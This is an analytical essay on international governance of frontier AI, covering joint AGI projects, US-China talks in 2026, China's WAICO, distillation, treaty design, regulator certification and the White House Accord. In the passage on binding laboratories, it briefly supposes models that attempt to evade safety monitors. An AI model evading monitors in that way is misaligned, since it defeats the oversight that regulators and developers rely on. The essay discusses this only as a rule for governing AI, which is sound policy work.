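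Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this design to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire companies to do the work. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights.

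The United States would have 52% of the votes and decide most questions alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or choosing its fundamental aims would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Four of the eight other founders could therefore block such a decision together.

This might not end the race, but it would reduce the number of competitors. In the 2013 model, with skill and enmity as in the earlier examples (μ = 1, e = 0.8), five separate laboratories run a 75% risk of disaster. If they merged into one Western and one Chinese project, the risk would fall to 37.5%. If the merger also made the two sides as hostile as the model allows, the risk would be 50%, still lower than with five laboratories.

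But China would not be a founder, although the plan encourages it to join later. Forethought also wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead. It accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop. That trade is worthwhile only if the project does stop, and a Chinese rival close behind would give it a strong reason not to.

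*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes keeping development inside companies but encouraging investors around the world to buy shares in them. It argues that this would be more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is near. In the race model, wide ownership might lower enmity, because a country loses less if its citizens own part of the winner. Shared ownership would not stop a government from racing if that government fears the winner's military power more than it values the dividends.

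### A partnership of mid-sized economies

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier AI together. These countries now have to rely on American or Chinese systems, or use less AI and fall behind. Members would pool chips, data and researchers, and govern the partnership collectively. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would have no inspectors and no power over anyone outside it.

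The worry about dependence is well founded. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Claude Mythos 5, ten days after European organisations first received it. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey use this episode to argue for the partnership, and add that countries need a say in how developers train and test models. They concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default, and that Europe has only about a tenth as much AI computing power as the United States.

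This plan adds another team to the race. The blueprint's stated aim is for the partnership to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. Under the same assumptions as before, a third equal team raises the risk from 37.5% to 58.3%. A team far behind might add little risk, because when capabilities are public the leader's caution depends only on its gap to the runner-up. The partnership would therefore be most dangerous if it reached the frontier.

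Its supporters can reply that democratic governments have less reason to hurry than companies do, and that Abecassis and colleagues expect its models to give members more influence in negotiations. The members could make this reply much stronger by promising in advance to respect any limit that the United States and China accept.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* instead proposes that middle powers make a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers. These countries have some leverage. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, make equipment that is essential to advanced chip factories. Withholding it would slow the leaders in the AI race, whereas a new laboratory would give them another competitor to stay ahead of.

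### What nuclear history can teach

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN. The plan would have given an international authority control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, much like the monopoly MAGIC would have on advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. They attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union also saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

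This is a serious problem for Intelsat for AGI, in which Washington has a majority, and for a chips agreement that US allies control. The MIRI draft does better, because it gives China an equal veto and would have the United States give up its lead. But in one account that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. A comparable AI treaty would need Washington and Beijing to believe that the technology threatens them whoever builds it, and they have not yet shown that they believe this.

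The nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, also took a long time to become strong. Governments founded it in 1957 but settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years later by Belfield's count. On that timetable, an AI agency founded in 2027 would get its model agreement in 2040. AI does not allow time for such gradual growth, although Belfield finds the IAEA's example encouraging. The chemical weapons inspectorate had its main powers from the day its treaty took effect in 1997, after more than a decade of negotiation. Negotiators can therefore avoid a weak start, but they may spend as many years negotiating first.

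Critics of the comparison also point out that companies develop frontier AI, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes, and that software is easy to copy. An inspector can find the gap in the accounts if a thief takes ten kilograms of enriched uranium, but copying a model leaves no gap because the original is still there.

Belfield replies that training, unlike the finished model, is as physical as enriching uranium. He expected the largest run in 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people. He may still be right about the largest run, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors who watched only the giant sites would miss a lot of training. Belfield had warned that his plans would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough.

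Secrecy is another weak point for a joint laboratory. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite the project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. One work in Hatz's review concludes that the key ideas would leak even with wartime security, and that rivals would stay close behind.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows what will not work. It counts against any plan that locks in one country's lead or postpones inspection powers.

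### One body or several

Many scholars expect AI to be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no body above them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives climate policy as an example, with its treaties, scientific panel, development funds and clubs of large economies. Separate bodies can work on different problems at the same time. Each can have the members it needs, so a dispute over military AI need not hold up a training programme for poor countries. They can also start without a treaty, which would be impossible to negotiate soon for many AI issues.

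Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, adds that a dispersed system has no single point of failure, because when politics blocks one forum, others stay open. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, and found that they had arrived at similar priorities without coordinating. The priorities he lists include accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers, and uses in climate and health. These are worthwhile, but none limits how fast a laboratory may build its next model, so agreement on them is weak evidence that governments could agree on restraint.

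The Carnegie Endowment also names two drawbacks. With nobody in charge, the bodies can leave gaps or contradict each other, and a dissatisfied country can turn to a friendlier forum or found a new one. AI governance already shows signs of the second problem. The network of testing institutes has no Chinese member, and China has proposed a world AI organisation of its own. If each group certified laboratories, developers would have reason to prefer whichever certificate was easier to get.

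Different jobs can call for different kinds of body. Limits and verification need one body, because the parties have to trust a single count of chips and reading of the rules. If one organisation counted a laboratory's cluster as research and another counted it as customer service, neither could say whether the laboratory had broken a limit. Scientific assessment gains from independent groups that check each other's work, and money for poorer countries can come from several funds. Even Scher and colleagues, who want very strong controls, expect the content of their draft to be spread across several agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons.

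### If the body becomes too powerful

A body strong enough to stop laboratories could also do a lot of harm. Under the MIRI draft, officials would know where the world's AI chips are, and governments would interview researchers about their work. An authoritarian government could use the same powers to find and silence critics.

Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think continuing as now is far riskier. They argue that if present trends continue, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest keeping the agency's authority narrow, sharing control among several countries and making its work transparent. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

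This reply works better for an inspectorate than for a joint laboratory. Inspectors who stop others from building superintelligence never own one. A joint laboratory such as MAGIC would eventually own one if its research succeeded, and by then it would have no competitor to restrain it. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) assume that some company, country or coalition will eventually build AGI. If they are right, a coalition with internal checks may be the safest owner. But if governments can prevent superintelligence or delay it for a long time, a joint laboratory creates a danger that an inspectorate avoids.

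Concentrated power is one of Forethought's main hesitations about an international project, and it intends the kill switches and divided weights to stop the United States from seizing the result. The plan also follows Intelsat in starting with a temporary agreement, which governments would have to replace with permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

A new agreement in 1973 weakened American control of Intelsat by capping the US share of votes at 40%. But American negotiators had expected their technological lead to shrink and had accepted in advance that they would lose influence. Forethought concedes that the US may be less willing to give up influence if its dominance in AI is growing. A country that already controls AGI would have little reason to accept worse terms, so the other members need their vetoes and kill switches from the start.

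AI companies could also capture the body through its inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors who can follow that work will probably come from the same small group, and many may hope to return to better-paid jobs in the companies they inspect. The treaty could require inspectors to sell their shares in AI companies and wait two years after leaving the body before joining one. The body would have to pay them enough to accept those terms.

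## Choosing the members and the order in which they join

Inspectors can enter only the countries that have joined. Negotiators could start with the United States and China, with a group of willing states that others join later, or with a treaty that every state helps to write.

| Opening | Coverage at the start | Time needed | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States and China first | Nearly all frontier laboratories | Months for a joint statement, probably one to two years for working arrangements | Either government |
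| A club that grows | Only the willing, perhaps without a leading AI power | A year or more to sign, longer to ratify | Nobody outside it, though one absent power can defeat its purpose |
| A universal treaty | Every state, at least on paper | Often more than a decade | Any determined state, if the talks run by consensus |

A universal treaty is the slowest option. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, it took effect in 1994, and the United States has never joined. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, finds no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) calls the UN's new AI bodies "mostly powerless", though able to set important agendas. A separate Chatham House analysis warns that consensus at the UN can reduce an agreement to whatever the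 least willing states will accept.

Clubs can be slow too. The Berlin think tank GPPi describes how governments made trade-offs to reach consensus on the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. Nearly two years later, according to Magliveras, fewer than half the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. A club also tends to attract countries that already agree with each other, but the race that most needs restraining is between two countries that disagree.

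Starting with the United States and China would cover most of the danger with only two signatories. But either could block any decision, and other countries may resent rules they had no part in writing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai has warned against letting AI governance become a closed club of a few technological powers.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments' officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a modest success to build on. The talks then lapsed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes the lapse mainly to staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over those models.

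Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but did not give its scope. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue could start within four to eight weeks, but Beijing had not confirmed this timetable. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that by 19 September the two sides had signed nothing and the AI chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped.

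Xi came to Washington a few days later. On 24 September, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. In public, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described it as a useful step at a summit without major breakthroughs. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

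Much of what newspapers have called agreement rests on the word of American officials.

| Point | Who stated it |
| --- | --- |
| The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI, with another exchange by November | Both |
| They will set up a channel for AI incidents | Both |
| The dialogue aims to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent, in May |
| The leaders chose to call the technology "super intelligence" | The White House; China's ministry still wrote "AI" |
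| The agenda includes checks on advanced systems before release | Bessent, before the Shenzhen meeting |
| Both leaders want "minimum guardrails" | Trump, after the Shenzhen meeting |
| Humans must take part in any major military decision that uses AI | Bessent, after the Shenzhen meeting |

Trump added that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The promise on military decisions is more specific and would extend the 2024 nuclear statement, but no one can rely on it until China confirms it.

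The incident channel is the firmest result, but it is still largely undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what a government should do after receiving a warning. If an AI agent being tested in California broke into a Chinese electricity company, American officials might think the intrusion too small to report, while Chinese officials, seeing only the break-in, might take it for an attack. An agreed threshold would settle in advance whether such an intrusion must be reported. The channel doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but each government would learn from running it whether the other reports honestly.

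On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Bessent called keeping America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The controls may give the United States more time and something to bargain with, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that any limit on AI is meant to keep China behind, which is how the Soviet Union read the Baruch Plan. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

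### Could either government accept binding terms?

Chatham House thinks that neither the United States nor China can join a serious agreement at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little by accepting limits from abroad. China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes. On this view, a serious agreement will probably come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become more politically damaging than cooperating.

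The argument about China is stronger against agreements that require testing models than against limits on computing power. Inspectors who test a model's capabilities need access to the model, but they can count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing the model's weights. China's position is therefore a reason to begin with limits on computing power, even though computing power is a less accurate measure of danger than a model's capabilities. Cai's conditions support the same conclusion. She would accept exchanges on incident reports and testing methods if they are reciprocal, but says China will not be "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone.

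The argument about the United States leaves out the limits of domestic law. Congress could regulate OpenAI without affecting the Chinese models that worry Bessent. Export controls can slow the development of those models, but they do not let American inspectors see how Chinese laboratories train them.

Even two willing governments would struggle to carry out an agreement, because the people who understand frontier models mostly lack authority over them. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap. The American testing institute has more expertise in evaluating these models than any other part of the government, but it cannot stop a release. In April the White House forced out the institute's new head after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the institute to pause publishing its evaluations. In China, several ministries have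 a claim to oversee the subject, and no evaluator has clear authority. Each government could narrow the gap before any treaty by naming one office that can both test models and make commitments on the state's behalf.

Asia Society expects it to take one to two years to produce several linked arrangements: technical exchanges between experts, political oversight, and narrow measures against risks that both sides recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. It treats loss of control as a possible topic only in its most optimistic scenario. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises on AI emergencies. These proposals counter the claim that cooperation is impossible, but none would restrain a race soon. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right that AI could replace a laboratory's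 research staff in 2027, the process might finish too late, after that has already happened.

### The organisation China is building

China has launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November, a ministry spokesman said it had 38 founding members.

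SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's first 37 members. It places 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The members include Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any EU country. They cover nearly half the world's population, but only China has laboratories close to the frontier.

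WAICO has little power. According to Magliveras, it has a Secretariat and a Council that decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None of these involves inspecting laboratories or limiting what they build. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's was the first, on 6 November. A member can leave with a year's notice.

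Members join WAICO mainly for practical help. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organization a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023.

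Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed body with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They scored each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's panel and Dialogue 0. WAICO was also the only organisation in the comparison that would admit any state, apply no test of values and put development first. The paper was written before the signing and gave the plan one point out of five for its formal structure. The July agreement has since added most of what was missing, at least on paper, including a secretariat and voting rules.

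Observers disagree about what China wants from WAICO. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees it as an attempt to normalise state control of information in AI governance. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks that so far it seems mostly to bring together aid that China already gives country by country. If she is right, WAICO could coexist with an inspectorate, training officials while the inspectorate checks laboratories. Some studies have found leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and Blablová suggests that WAICO could help by spreading better testing.

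WAICO could obstruct an agreement in two ways. It might offer developers a certificate that is easier to get than one from a Western institute. It also encourages open-source development, and a poor country may reasonably regard a free model as the most useful benefit of membership. If an agreement later tried to stop the release of dangerous open-weight models, joining it would mean WAICO's members giving up part of what they joined WAICO for.

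### How wide the coverage must be

A restraint agreement needs to include, from its first day, the countries whose laboratories could reach a dangerous capability soon after the leaders stop. The gap between leaders and followers roughly indicates which countries these are. The rest of the 193 UN member states can join later.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap between open and closed models depends on what one measures, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The gap is also longer when open models are compared with models that American laboratories have not released.

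Suppose the American laboratories agree to stop just after one of them releases a closed model with a dangerous ability, but China does not join. At the present pace, the agreement might gain only about three months before a Chinese laboratory published the weights of an equally capable model, which anyone could then run. If China joined, the agreement would cover the developers of the leading closed models and of both open-weight models in Raschka's comparison.

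The Netherlands and Japan should join early because they make chip-making equipment. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so it would need a separate arrangement. For other countries, membership could depend on capability. The agreement might, for example, require members to bring in any country with a laboratory less than a year behind the limit, before that laboratory reaches it.

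The three-month figure assumes that followers would keep moving at the same speed after the leaders stopped. Their speed depends partly on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer might put a million questions to a leading model and train its own to give similar answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

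Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

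Which countries must join depends partly on how much of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader. A follower might be three months behind and normally keep pace with the leader. If copying provides 80% of its progress and ends when the leader stops, its own research moves at a fifth of the normal speed, and it needs 3/0.2 = 15 months to catch up. If copying provides only 20%, it needs 3/0.8 = 3.75 months. The 15-month figure is too long, because a follower can keep copying the leader's existing models until it matches them. Still, if Washington's account is right, American laboratories could pause alone for quite a while, provided they also protected their models' outputs. If the people close to the Chinese developers are right, a pause of more than a few months requires China's agreement. Nobody has published a good measurement of the share that comes from copying, and the planned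 dialogue would be a sensible place to ask for one.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of a club that grew to include every country. It took effect in January 1989 and gave countries outside it two reasons to join.

The first was trade. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later restrictions covered exports and products such as refrigerators. Suppose joining costs a country 4 units a year, and its trade in these goods is worth 10. When members account for a fifth of that trade, staying out costs the country 2, so it stays out. Once they account for more than two fifths, joining is cheaper, and when the country joins, it raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries.

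Financial help was another major reason countries joined. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals, and these countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified.

AI is a harder case in two respects. Manufacturers could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals at a tolerable price, but there is no harmless substitute for being first to a decisive technology. Trade limits would also be harder to apply. A customs officer can find the chemical in a refrigerator, but the Montreal parties decided in 1993 that it was not feasible to restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. Most of what people produce with AI is similar, since a drug that a forbidden model helped to design looks like any other drug. Members could more easily restrict the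 sale of AI services and advanced chips.

How well such restrictions work also depends heavily on who joins first. If the United States and its allies closed their market to outsiders, a country could turn to China for models, training and cloud computing, which WAICO could arrange. If China were also a member, outsiders would have no comparable supplier. This is a strong reason to begin with the United States and China and offer membership to others afterwards.

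The entry-into-force clause can require both powers to ratify before the agreement takes effect, so that neither has to slow down while the other is still deciding. The list of states whose ratification is required should stay short. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, still have not done so. If each state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 90% for two states and 10% for 44.

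A treaty can use a formula to set which ratifications it needs without naming any country. The Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together used two thirds of the chemicals it controlled, before it took effect. An AI agreement could use a share of the world's computing power in the same way, but the United States has so much of it that a two-thirds threshold would give the country a veto, even if the text didn't name it.

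### Paying for restraint with knowledge

Trade limits make it worse for a country to stay outside the body, and a leader can also give a country that is behind a reason to join. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes an exchange in which the follower gives up the dangerous technology in return for a share of the leader's other discoveries.

 The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, since it promises help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that renounce the bomb.

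The follower accepts if the shared knowledge is worth more to it than racing. If winning is worth 100 to the follower, its chance of winning is 10%, and racing costs it 8, then racing is worth 10% × 100 − 8 = 2, and the follower would accept shared knowledge worth 5.

The exchange backfires when the shared knowledge also helps the follower build what it promised not to. If the leader's methods raise the follower's chance of winning to 25%, racing becomes worth 17 to the follower. It can then take the knowledge and race anyway, and the leader will have helped create a closer rival. That rival may also be more reckless, like the hostile states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that are only somewhat behind.

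Much AI knowledge has both civilian and military uses. A method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital and a weapons laboratory equally. The leader can reduce the danger by sharing results, such as new medicines or tools for repairing software, before it shares methods. It can also offer a model as a hosted service instead of handing over the weights, so that it can withdraw access after a breach. But followers have reason to distrust a benefit that the leader can switch off, as Washington did with Europe's access to Claude Mythos 5. To make such an offer credible, the leader could share in instalments, each due after inspectors confirm that the follower has kept its side. The schedule could be written into the treaty so that neither government can change it alone.

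## Binding the laboratories through their governments

A treaty between the United States and China would not by itself oblige OpenAI or DeepSeek to do anything, because treaties bind the states that join them and international law places very few duties on companies. Since companies build most frontier AI, each government would have to turn its treaty commitments into domestic rules that its laboratories must obey.

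Suppose a treaty between two countries forbids laboratories to use any model above a certain capability score until monitors reliably catch its attempts to evade them. Each country passes the rule into law, a regulator writes it into the laboratory's licence, an auditor checks the monitors, and a court penalises a laboratory that ignores the rule. If each step had an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all four work would be 41% in one country and 17% in both.

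### Where the chain breaks

Some states never pass the laws a treaty requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to make the banned conduct a crime at home, but more than twenty years after it took effect, about two fifths of them still lacked legislation covering all the basic measures. Other states pass a law that weakens what they agreed to in the treaty. The 1998 American act implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give.

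A law can also exempt the most worrying projects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions it covers, and that the EU's AI Act has one too. Governments often regulate these fields through unpublished rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule exists. Under such an exemption, a laboratory could do its riskiest training on a military contract. To prevent this, the treaty would have to apply its limit whoever the customer is.

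A licence has force only if the laboratory needs something the government controls. Belfield suggests using chips, so that only developers who accept oversight may accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. He would also require a company to argue in writing before such a run that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do for their plants. This works only if the regulator has staff who can judge the argument.

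Penalties are often too small. If breaking a rule is worth $500 million to a company and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $1 billion to deter it. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Suspending a licence works better because the penalty grows with the amount of business the company would lose.

Finally, a company can move to a country with weaker rules. Shipowners have registered their ships abroad for decades, and three registries (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) now hold more than two fifths of the world's merchant fleet by capacity. A laboratory could even keep its headquarters where it is and rent a data centre abroad for training.

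Governments can partly regulate AI companies based or operating abroad. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, much as ports inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. But this doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. To cover those, the home country's law has to apply to the company's operations abroad, as American bribery law already does. Belfield's proposal would require American companies to report large computing jobs in the data centres they own abroad. A company could still escape its home country's law by moving its headquarters too, so the host country also needs a reason to regulate it.

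### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed such a reason in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 white paper that appears in GovAI's *International institutions and agreements*. Under their plan, called jurisdictional certification, an international organisation would certify each country's system of oversight rather than companies or AI projects. Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware such as AI chips. Certification could require states to apply these trade rules, so that no state could keep its certificate while supplying a haven.

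Examiners might ask whether the regulator can demand a laboratory's records, how many of the regulator's staff can evaluate a model, and when it last stopped a laboratory from doing something. They would not need to see model weights, which China is unwilling to show outsiders. The plan also leaves each laboratory under its own government, so it fits the American preference for national institutions better than an international inspectorate does. One political obstacle is that all G20 members have endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that discourages new regulatory agencies for AI. A government could avoid creating a new agency by giving the job to an existing ministry.

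Aviation and banking have used similar methods for decades.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited its member states' safety oversight since 1999. It checks their laws, inspectors and licensing, and scores each state by the share of ICAO's requirements it meets. The world average rose slowly, from a little over 60% in the early 2010s to nearly 70% a decade later. ICAO publishes warnings about the worst cases. Thailand received one in June 2015 and cleared it in October 2017.

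ICAO can't close an airport, but a country with a large market can put pressure on other countries to meet ICAO's standards by restricting their airlines' access. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation regulators on whether they meet those standards. Airlines from a country that fails may keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones. India lost its good rating in January 2014 and regained it about 14 months later. Mexico regained its rating four months after a downgrade in 2010, but took 28 months after a second downgrade in 2021. Thailand was downgraded in December 2015 and didn't regain its rating until April 2025.

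The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. Between 2010 and early 2023, it listed about 100 countries, and roughly three quarters of them reformed enough to be removed. FATF doesn't fine countries on its grey list, but banks and investors become wary of them. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

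These results suggest that certification can change how governments behave, provided large markets act on the verdict. They also suggest that governments find it easier to change their laws than their practice. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to take effective action. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn of a similar failure in *AI Certification*, in which the certificate stands for practices that nobody carries out. They advise basing certificates on criteria that stay valuable and adjusting the technical ones as AI changes. For a regulator, the lasting criteria would include its powers and its independence from the companies, while a compute threshold might need changing every few months.

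Timing is a harder problem. The FATF normally gives a country a year to fix its faults before listing it, and Mexico's 28 months would be many times longer than the lead most laboratories have over their rivals. A body for AI would have to suspend chip sales to a country as soon as it found a serious fault there, and hear the country's objections afterwards.

The plan is also weakest against the countries that matter most. FATF has listed Turkey and South Africa, which are members, but by 2025 it had never listed a G7 country. The United States has no national regulator that licenses frontier models, so it would probably fail an honest examination today, and few governments could manage without buying American AI. Certification therefore looks unlikely to make the United States and China agree to restrain themselves, though it looks like a good way to close havens once they have agreed.

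### The White House Accord

The United States instead has a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "Super Intelligence" in the name refers to AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, did not sign.

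Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

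The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
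| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum in-house standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the independent board committee (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The Accord has moved much faster than a treaty could. Its last deadline falls four months after it was signed, whereas the Council of Europe's convention on AI was still unratified after nearly two years. An international body could adopt the four layers almost unchanged by certifying only states whose law requires them. The Accord's deadlines would also be a useful model, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor.

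But a promise to hire an auditor commits a company to little. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the January standards are internal, so a company could set low standards and pass. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that misses a deadline or withdraws faces no legal penalty, and foreign competitors have made no commitments.

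The companies also choose their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, but the conflict of interest is no weaker. A certifying body could require states to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all laboratories.

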